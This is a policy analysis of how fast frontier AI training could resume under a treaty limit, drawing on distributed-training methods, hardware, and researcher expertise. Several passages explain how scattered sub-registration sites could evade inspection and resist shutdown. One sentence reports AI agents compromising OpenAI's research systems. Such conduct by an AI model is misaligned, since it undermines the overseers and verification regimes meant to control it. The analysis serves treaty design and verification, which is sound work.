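Mixed-use clusters such as Colossus 1 are the most urgent concern. Colossus 1 combines about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips with about 30,000 newer GB200s, and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes it as suitable for both training and inference. Chips of different speeds are awkward to combine in one training run because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, but an operator could leave out the GB200s and still have about 200,000 chips of similar speed. Many of the chips that the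 five leading developers were using for research and training at the end of 2025 must have been in clusters like this.

A large rack can do some training with no outside links. A rack of 72 GB200s has the computing power of about 180 H100s, measured by 8-bit speed. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and the rack would reach that level in about two months at half its top speed. At the same speed, it would need more than six months to match the training run of DeepSeek-V3. A single rack is too slow for a frontier model, but a treaty's drafters could not assume it is harmless just because it is isolated.

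Smaller servers also run short of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must store the model, the corrections to its weights and a record of earlier corrections. A 671-billion-weight model therefore needs almost 11 terabytes, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64. Training even one copy of the model would take 17 such servers, connected by fast links.

Some chips sold mainly for inference can also train models. The H20, for example, is slow at arithmetic but can still run training software. Chips that are physically unable to train would be more useful to a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the measures that need an early start, so an agreement signed soon would have to deal mostly with chips that can both train and run models.

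### Data, software and test runs

Training text takes up little space. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each occupy 40 terabytes, which an operator could copy to a new site in about an hour over a 100-gigabit link. Storage has to be fast mainly because the system regularly saves its progress, and each save can be around 10 terabytes for a model with 671 billion weights. A developer that trained models before the limit would already have suitable data, but one that had only served other companies' models might spend months collecting and cleaning it.

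Switching from serving to training also requires different software. A training program has to divide the model among thousands of chips, combine the corrections they calculate and recover from faults, and a serving program doesn't do any of this in the same way. A company that has trained on the same type of chip can reuse its code, perhaps in days, but moving to another type takes longer. Anthropic already trains and runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it could use a wider range of sites than a developer that has used only one type.

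Poor software can waste most of a cluster's computing power. xAI at one point got only about 11 percent of the top speed of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to an internal memo described by the news site The Information. A researcher at a rival said that most of xAI's competitors found 40 percent hard to exceed. The 50 percent assumed in the calculations so far is therefore optimistic. With 100,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 days at 50 percent and 53 days at 11 percent. Engineers can use test runs to find such problems before they commit to a long run. This testing might take anywhere from a few days to several months, depending on the team's experience with the hardware.

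Hardware faults also matter more in training. A single fault can stop every chip in a training run, whereas a failed inference server loses only its own requests, and others can take over. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Meta's run still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time because its software saved progress and restarted quickly. An experienced team can manage faults at this rate, but a new one would probably lose weeks learning how.

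New hardware can also have problems that software can't fix. Overheating delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 racks by months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them. If a data center has served users for a year, its operators have already dealt with most such problems, which gives a converted site an advantage over a new one.

### Reinforcement learning on poorly linked servers

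This applies most strongly to pre-training. Reinforcement learning has two stages, and only the second needs fast links between copies of the model. The first stage is inference: copies of the model generate many attempts at a task, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code, and a program or another model scores them. In the second stage, a training cluster uses the scores to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the servers that generate the next attempts.

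Generation often takes most of the time, though measurements vary widely:

| Source | Share of time spent generating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | 49–58% | A 32-billion-weight model; the higher figure is for longer reasoning |
| *BatchGen* (2026) | 60–80% | DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20s |
| *History Rhymes* (2025) | 84–91% | Answers of up to 16,000 fragments |
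| *History Rhymes* | more than 95% | Answers of up to 32,000 fragments or more |

Longer answers account for some of the differences, because the server has to produce each answer one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on the one before. If generation takes 80 percent of the chip time, four-fifths of the chips could be on poorly linked servers. That is a rough guide, since some of the measured time is spent waiting. In *BatchGen*'s tests, the last few long answers took up 30 to 80 percent of the generation stage while most of the chips' capacity was idle. Better scheduling would reduce the number of chips needed for generation.

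The two stages can also run at the same time on different machines. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate attempts on one group of chips while another group updates the model. The generating servers may then use slightly outdated weights, which developers can tolerate within limits. At one byte per weight, a new version of a 671-billion-weight model takes 54 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link and about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit one. Ordinary servers could therefore receive new weights every few minutes, even though their links are far too slow to exchange corrections every 10 seconds.

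Generation doesn't need fast arithmetic either. *CTRL* (2026) measured both stages on a server of H100s and found that the chips' main arithmetic units were active 10 percent of the time during generation and 56 percent during updates. Memory speed was the main limit on generation. H20s have fast memory, so counting them by FLOP/s understates their usefulness for rebuilding. China could generate attempts on its H20s and save its faster, better-linked chips for the updates.

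Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the contrast their bandwidth test relies on is weaker for reinforcement learning and for LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights and so has fewer corrections to exchange. The problem is greatest with a developer that already has a strong pre-trained model, because it could skip pre-training and start with reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains in ability. Scher and Thiergart would begin inspections by excluding data centers that can't support a large training run. Under that rule, inspectors could wrongly exclude a site full of isolated servers that was generating reinforcement learning attempts for a training cluster elsewhere.

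## Training one model across scattered commercial clusters

Pre-training is harder to spread across sites than reinforcement learning, but developers no longer have to do all of it in one place. Low-communication training lets separate groups of chips work independently for many steps and exchange updates rarely. Without it, the size of a training run depends on the largest well-linked site, and even the largest holds only a small part of the civilian base. Colossus 2, for example, has about 3 percent of the AI computing power likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026. An operator that could link its sites could train one model on far more of its chips.

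### Why ordinary training needs one site

In ordinary training, all copies of the model must combine their corrections at every step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how slow this would be over home internet lines for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and took roughly 235,000 steps to train. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

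Slow links between sites delay training, and one slow or failed site would hold up all the others. To train across several sites, an operator therefore has to reduce both the traffic between them and the time they spend waiting for each other.

### From local SGD to Decoupled DiLoCo

The simplest low-communication method is local SGD, which Stich described in 2019. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model through repeated small corrections to its weights. In local SGD, each site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then average their weights and continue from the average. They exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls H-fold.

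The copies drift apart as they train on different text, and a plain average of their weights wastes some of what each has learned. DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, combines them better. Each site measures how far its weights have moved since the last exchange, and the sites average these movements:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site)

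Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the set of weights they shared after the last exchange, and θ_site is one site's weights after its H steps. Local SGD would subtract Δ from θ_start. DiLoCo applies Δ as one large correction with momentum, so movements in the same direction build up from one exchange to the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum greatly improves the finished model. The original DiLoCo tests went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

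DiLoCo sends less data in total but still in large bursts. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into parts and exchanges each part at a different time. The sites keep training during an exchange and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that this method, with updates rounded to 4 bits per weight, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

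Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the need for sites to keep pace with one another. Each site trains at its own speed and sends its updates to a central program. The program waits for a minimum number of sites to report, which can be as few as one, and gives the others a little longer if there is time to spare. It then combines the updates, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the result to all the sites. If a site fails, the others carry on and it can rejoin later.

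Douillard and colleagues tested this with simulated failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. Divided into eight independent groups, the chips did useful work 88 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the figure was 58 percent, even with software that drops the failed part and continues. A model with 5 billion weights scored almost the same on text tests either way, at 69.8 and 69.7 percent. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, and no model in the paper's scaling tests had more than 9 billion weights, so the results are better evidence about coping with failures than about the quality of a frontier model.

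Two of their smaller experiments are especially relevant to commercial data centers. In one, they trained a model on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest, and matched the quality of a run in which every group waited for the slowest. Sites with different chips might therefore still be able to work together, despite the trouble SpaceX had with mixed chips when it tried to join Colossus 1 to its newer campuses. In the other experiment, groups of chips joined and left during the run, to imitate the spare capacity that data centers have at night. Quadrupling the number of groups for part of the run cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary training. A company might be able to train on capacity its customers aren't using and keep serving all of them. However, both experiments used models with 2 billion weights, and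 a model near the frontier would have to be far larger.

### How much traffic this saves

Covenant AI, for example, trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet. In each cycle, every participant trained for 30 steps in 20 minutes and then exchanged updates (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

At four bytes per weight, a full set of updates takes up 288 gigabytes. Covenant AI's software shrank this about 146-fold. From every 4,096 values, it kept the 64 largest, rounded each to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position, so it stored 14 bits for one value in 64 instead of 32 bits for every value. It saved what it had left out and added it to the next round, so that small but persistent corrections were not lost.

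| Method | Data each copy sends in 30 steps | Average speed needed over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange at every step | 8,640 gigabytes | 58 gigabits per second |
| Full exchange every 30 steps | 288 gigabytes | 1.9 gigabits per second |
| Compressed exchange every 30 steps | 2 gigabytes | 13 megabits per second |

Together, the two changes cut traffic about 4,400-fold. The saving is about 2,200-fold compared with sending corrections at two bytes per weight, as many developers already do. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, including the time to prepare and combine the updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

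Covenant-72B's methods could also make training more practical in some data centers built for inference. For a 671-billion-weight model on a single 100-gigabit link, they would cut the 107-second exchange to about 1.5 seconds, and the servers would make that exchange every five minutes instead of every 10 seconds. These figures assume the methods work as well on a model nine times larger than Covenant-72B, but even a much worse result would remove most of the waiting.

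Low-communication training does not reduce traffic within a single copy of the model, so the 17 or so servers that hold one copy of that 671-billion-weight model still need fast links to one another. The method is therefore useful for joining racks or clusters that can each hold a whole copy. It helps much less with a building full of isolated servers, unless the developer settles for a smaller model or splits the model across them, which is harder.

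### Large data centers joined by fiber

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two terms that are often used interchangeably. Distributed training runs across several clusters, while decentralized training runs on computing power that a community contributes. For a training limit, the network links between sites matter as much as who owns the sites. A few large data centers with their own fiber can train in ways that hundreds of small sites on ordinary internet lines can't, even if one company owns all the small sites.

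With enough fiber, large sites may not need low-communication methods. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a design for 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect the sites, which would draw 10 gigawatts in total and hold about 3.7 million chips. They could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That run would use 100 times as much compute as the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest at the time.

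The sites in this design exchange full corrections at every step. Each step takes about five seconds, and Epoch AI limited each exchange to a quarter of a second so that the exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent. Light covers the distance in only 24 milliseconds. Sending the corrections for a model with 72 trillion weights is harder and requires links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But the whole network would cost around $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

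Epoch AI designed this network to get around power shortages, and the design assumes new buildings and cables. A government that had just decided to break a training limit could not lay 4,800 kilometers of fiber in a few weeks, so the speed of conversion depends on what companies have already connected. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that, according to the founder of SemiAnalysis, Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. SpaceX's trouble linking its campuses shows that owning several large sites isn't enough to train one model across them.

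Low-communication training reduces the bandwidth needed between data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get without new cables. The run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional data exchange. In a simulation of eight data centers, the bandwidth requirement fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. An operator without dedicated fiber could therefore start with its existing connections, though a frontier model has many times more weights than Google's test model and would need correspondingly more bandwidth or stronger compression.

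*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, examines whether European countries could use distributed training to develop frontier models. It estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The US figure is far below what Epoch AI's sales data imply, so the study evidently counts only part of each region's chips. The ratio of about 1 to 11 is more informative than the totals, and it hardly depends on whether the conversion uses 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Confirmed and likely plans would narrow the gap to about 1 to 6 by 2030.

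Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training adds no chips but allows Europe to combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. Utilities are also more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and governments find it easier to cooperate when several countries host part of the project. If all 123,000 H100-equivalents could work on one run at half their top 8-bit speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, ignoring any efficiency lost by spreading the run across sites. Policymakers would miss this possibility if they designed a training limit that treated European clusters as harmless because each was modest in size. A secret project involving several governments would be hard to organize, so distributed training is mainly a way for countries to leave a limit openly or to compete outside it.

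### Small sites on ordinary internet lines

Small companies and volunteers have run most of the training done over ordinary internet connections. In one of the largest early runs, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on up to 14 servers. The servers exchanged updates every 100 steps and spent about 18 percent of their time waiting.

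Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation to train. Covenant AI let anyone with a sufficiently powerful server join. A blockchain-based system checked each participant's updates and rewarded those that improved the model. At least 70 participants took part, with an average of 17 contributing at any time. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the most of any published run using a DiLoCo-family method. This is above the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require inspectors' approval and about half the level at which it would ban training. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do the same computation in about 80 minutes at half its top 8-bit speed.

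The finished model, Covenant-72B, was respectable but dated. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). It was trained on a little more than half as much text. Better training data probably helped, because developers have improved it a lot since 2023. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that training across scattered clusters had no drawbacks. According to *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

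Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a later run in which the company Macrocosmos divided a 100-billion-weight model into 16 stages, each on a different machine, so that no participant had to hold a whole copy. Macrocosmos ran three copies of the model across five US data centers, and the machines trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached side by side. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion fragments of text, having used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the computation used for Covenant-72B. The run showed that the system works at this size, but it did not produce a useful model.

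Small teams with conventional access to chips can already carry out much larger training runs. Hall (2026) announced in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin, an open research project with ten full-time staff, had started a three-month run that would use about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines to generate attempts at problems and improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. The machines generating attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

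In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought that bandwidth would not prevent this but doubted that organizers could gather enough chips this decade. For comparison, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

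That doubt applies to start-ups and volunteer projects, which have to gather every chip they use. It applies much less to a government or a large cloud company, which may already control hundreds of thousands of chips. Such an organization has had no reason to train over slow network connections because it can build a proper data center. A training limit with inspectors at every large site would give it a reason to do so.

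### Predictions beyond the tested scale

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test a weakness in MIRI's own draft agreement. The agreement relies on any single cluster below the registration size of 16 H100-equivalents (by 16-bit speed) being slow. The simulator estimates what a well-funded developer could train with many such clusters, ordinary internet connections and up to two years.

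The simulator starts with the raw number of operations and reduces it wherever scattered training is less efficient than training at one site. Long gaps between exchanges reduce it by about 2 to 10 percent, and compression by about 1 percent, a figure Rahman assumed based on Covenant-72B. The number of copies usually causes the largest reduction. Each copy learns from different text, so its weights move in a slightly different direction, and averaging many copies cancels some of what they learned. Averaging preserves between 15 and 90 percent of the computation's value, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. Splitting one copy across several sites reduces the value further.

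Limited memory also makes training less efficient. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so an operator with many sites ends up training that model on far more text than is ideal, and each extra operation improves it less. Developers often overtrain models somewhat because small models are cheaper to run, but Rahman's largest cases go well beyond that.

Rahman finds that sites below the proposed registration size could together exceed every threshold now in law or under serious discussion. The hardware would cost under $2 million to pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, tens of millions to pass the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, and billions to pass the 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. At 10^25 FLOP, the scattered hardware costs about three times as much as hardware at one site. For a scattered run of 10^26 FLOP, the simulator predicts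 a model about as good as an efficient single-site run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would produce.

These predictions are much better supported at the lower end. The 10^24 FLOP ban threshold is only about twice the compute of the Covenant-72B run, so it would be surprising if a capable developer could not reach it. The 10^26 case is about 200 times larger than any published run of this type. Rahman acknowledges that the tests behind the main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. The simulator extrapolates from these tests to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The loss from averaging many copies is the largest factor in most of the results, and its estimate is among those Rahman extrapolates furthest.

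The simulator's estimates could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Rahman generally chose pessimistic values beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B compressed its updates much better than was first assumed in the simulator. But the estimates also depend on the developer having tens of trillions of tokens of good text, every site reporting on time, and nobody discovering the project while it runs for up to two years. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a large network, because hundreds of sites need many people to install and maintain them, and any of those people could report the project. Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

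A simpler estimate also suggests that training across many small sites wastes computation. Epoch AI notes from published tests that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, with one copy per site, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one site for the same result, and three sites would need about 1.24 times as much. The penalty for a handful of sites may be even smaller, since Douillard and colleagues found little or no loss with eight groups in their newer tests.

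### What scattering adds to the civilian base

Spreading a training run across sites helps least when the operator already has a giant site. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, measured by 8-bit speed. At 30 percent of its top speed, it could do a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in nine days. Joining it to other sites would save only a few days, and engineers might spend longer than that getting the connection to work.

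Linking sites adds more in China, where the largest sites are much smaller. At the same 30 percent, that run would take about 120 days at Huawei's Horinger data center. Adding the two similar sites that Cottier and Bye identified would cut that to about 50 days, including the 1.24-fold penalty. Chinese operators would also have to combine Huawei's chips with Nvidia's to use most of the country's computing power. Google's tests with mixed chips are encouraging but covered only its own designs, which share the same software.

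| Arrangement | Evidence so far | Cost compared with one large site |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites with dedicated fiber | Google has trained Gemini models this way; Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-weight model | In Epoch AI's design, up to 5% more time and under 1% more for construction |
| Large sites with existing links | Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions | Perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 times the computation for three to eight sites, or less with newer methods |
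| Many small sites on the internet | Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About three times the hardware cost at 10^25 FLOP, and much more at 10^26 |

A country with many chips but no giant data center can therefore rebuild faster by training across a few large sites. Hundreds of small sites take longer to set up and waste much of their computing power, but each could stay below the size that requires registration, so they suit a slow, secret program better than a sudden breakout.

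A scattered run is also harder to stop. Destroying one large site, which MIRI's draft allows as a last resort, would end a conventional run there. A run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo could lose a site and continue more slowly, so stopping it would mean finding and disabling most of the sites. Before a limit takes effect, its drafters would therefore need to count the computing power each owner could combine and the fiber between that owner's sites, not just the size of the owner's largest data center.

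This flexibility makes the engineering more complicated. Each additional site has its own faults, network and local staff, and engineers have to adapt the training software to all of them. Google's DiLoCo team has worked on these methods since at least 2023, and Macrocosmos ran about 750 experiments before it attempted Orion-100B. An operator without that experience would probably get a single large site running first, even if it had far more chips elsewhere.

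## The engineers and researchers who could restart frontier training

Most engineers with that experience would keep their jobs under a training limit. How quickly they could restart frontier training depends on how similar their permitted work was to it and, increasingly, on how much of the work AI can do for them.

### Skills that commercial work would preserve

Official job statistics describe AI research too vaguely to track it, so Epoch AI published a more detailed list of tasks. Bogaart and colleagues say it has more than 60. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, groups the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing it, building code and datasets, running the training, analyzing the results and communicating them. A commercial service also involves all six phases, but the content of the work differs. The table gives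 estimates of how well commercial work would maintain the main skills under a limit like MIRI's.

| Skill | What a frontier run needs | How well commercial work would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale systems | Keeping thousands of chips in step for weeks, handling faults, writing fast code for each type of chip | Mostly: serving users needs the same chips and operators, but not long runs in step |
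| Data | Collecting and cleaning text, choosing the mix | Partly: small models need data too, but can't show which mix suits a huge one |
| Pre-training | Choosing the model's size and settings, noticing when a run is going wrong | Poorly at large scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Writing tasks and automatic graders, then updating the model | Well for tasks and graders, less well for large updates |
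| Evaluation | Measuring what a model can do and where it fails | Almost completely |

Pre-training skills are the most exposed to training limits because developers choose the settings for a large run by extrapolating from many small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but do poorly in larger ones. MIRI's draft would permit approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the computation used for Grok 4. Teams could stay in practice at that size without learning what goes wrong in runs 500 times larger.

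Expertise in reinforcement learning would decline less. MIRI's draft allows post-training of up to 10^23 FLOP, and much of the skill lies in building environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that Anthropic was hiring for several teams that build them. Companies that sell AI agents need similar simulations to test their products, so this work would continue lawfully.

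OpenAI's experience last summer suggests that restricted researchers would move to the nearest work still allowed. In July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on one of them, Astra, for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These restrictions were recent, though, and a limit lasting years would push people further from frontier work.

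### How many people have these skills

Public staff figures are patchy. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic in late 2023. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, but this figure is imprecise. Epoch AI warns that headcounts for both companies come out only sporadically and can already be months old. Comparisons with Google DeepMind are also unreliable, because OpenAI's total includes support jobs that, at Google, may belong to divisions other than DeepMind.

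Only a minority of these people train models. In March 2026, research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, according to Denain and Hutcheson. Sales and customer support made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 total openings and about 50 in research. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, which can differ a lot from whom it employs. If research also accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's staff, the company would have about 600 researchers, plus the engineers who run its training systems.

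Building a strong model may take even fewer people. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. The Marin project has only ten full-time staff, but its training run is far from the frontier. A country trying to rebuild would probably need a few hundred people with the right experience.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier development. The figure ranges from thousands, if only technical staff at frontier companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and AI chip company employee does. The pool in China is growing in a way that matters for conversion, because developers there are hiring people to run their own sites. Epoch AI found a DeepSeek posting for a data center job in Inner Mongolia and a Moonshot posting for someone to coordinate rented cloud capacity with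 the company's own computing centers.

These people are expensive. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Chips still cost developers more. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 2.5 to 3 times as much on computing for research and development as on staff in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures from their stock-market documents. A government that already controlled the chips could afford the people, but getting them to join a banned project and keep it secret could be harder.

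### Whether the know-how would fade

Some writers on arms control hope that a long enough ban would make a technology hard to recover even if nobody destroyed the blueprints. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), makes the classic argument for this. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, and perhaps could not. Nuclear weapons designers told them that the work depended on judgment as well as equations and computer programs, and that people learned this judgment by working with experienced designers. If design stopped and no new generation learned it, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft. Nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in that limited sense. A ban on nuclear tests alone could start this process.

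MacKenzie and Spinardi support this with the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its copy until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in 1947. These delays are limited evidence, because both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium. The later American case of Fogbank, a secret warhead material, is clearer. When the United States tried to resume making it after a break of about a decade, most of the staff had left and few records remained. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers did not know was important.

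Something similar could happen in AI. Code records what a team did but often not why, and a setting that looks arbitrary may be there because an earlier run failed without it. People would leave too. If 15 percent of a training team left each year and nobody replaced them, 61 percent would remain after three years and 20 percent after ten. New chips would also make old code less useful.

Even so, AI know-how should last much better than bomb-making know-how. A weapons designer's notes describe a device that someone still has to build, whereas a developer can store the training program and run it again. Logs record how the model's errors fell during training, so a new team can compare its run with the old one hour by hour. Researchers have published many of the methods. The finished models also survive, and permitted work would keep many of the same people using the same chips.

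The know-how has also spread quickly in recent years. DeepSeek and xAI were both founded in 2023, and both had models near the frontier within about two years. xAI recruited experienced people from other laboratories, while DeepSeek relied mainly on young graduates of Chinese universities. If the figures above are right, at least 94 percent of Anthropic's staff joined after late 2023, and the company stayed at the frontier. But these new staff learned alongside experts, an opportunity that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a long ban would remove.

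If the limit lasted three to five years, lost know-how would probably add weeks or a few months to rebuilding, mainly in large-scale pre-training. Over 20 years, the loss could be much larger if people still had to do the work.

### AI systems as substitute staff

The models that would stay in service under a training limit already do some AI research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. This spending has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI.

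Agents are also starting to pass on the unwritten knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought people could learn only from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at troubleshooting the company's systems. With such an agent and the old code and logs, a newcomer could recover much of what the original team knew.

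People still do a lot of the work in AI development. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's researchers still decide which ideas to pursue. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

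Tests outside the laboratories also found limits. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every contributor thought it more likely than not that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

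The evidence for full replacement is therefore still weak, but rebuilding does not require full replacement. Google's 88 percent measures how often a human took part, not how many humans a project needs. One engineer who steers ten agents contributes to every change and may still do the work of several people. Regaining the old frontier is also easier to delegate than new research, because the team knows its target and can check each step against the old logs. The weaknesses Epoch AI found would matter more to a team trying to go beyond the old frontier.

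As AI takes over more of this work, inference chips become part of the talent base as well as the computing base. Scher explains that most AI research now needs both experts and computing power, but once AI can do the research, it needs only computing power. The amount could be small. If 1,000 researchers each used $7,000 worth of AI a day, the total of $7 million a day would rent about 117,000 H100s around the clock, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. That is 0.3 percent of the computing power likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026. The real number of chips is probably lower, since AI companies charge customers more than the chips cost.

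This also weakens the hope that know-how will fade, because a stored model keeps its skills indefinitely and a government can copy it onto as many chips as it controls. A country with few experienced researchers but plenty of inference chips could gain the most, provided it had a capable enough model. It might use one that its own companies had built, download one with public weights or steal one.

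### Restricting research as well as training

MIRI's draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on computation, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. The ban would cover work that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, which could include new methods of decentralized training. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

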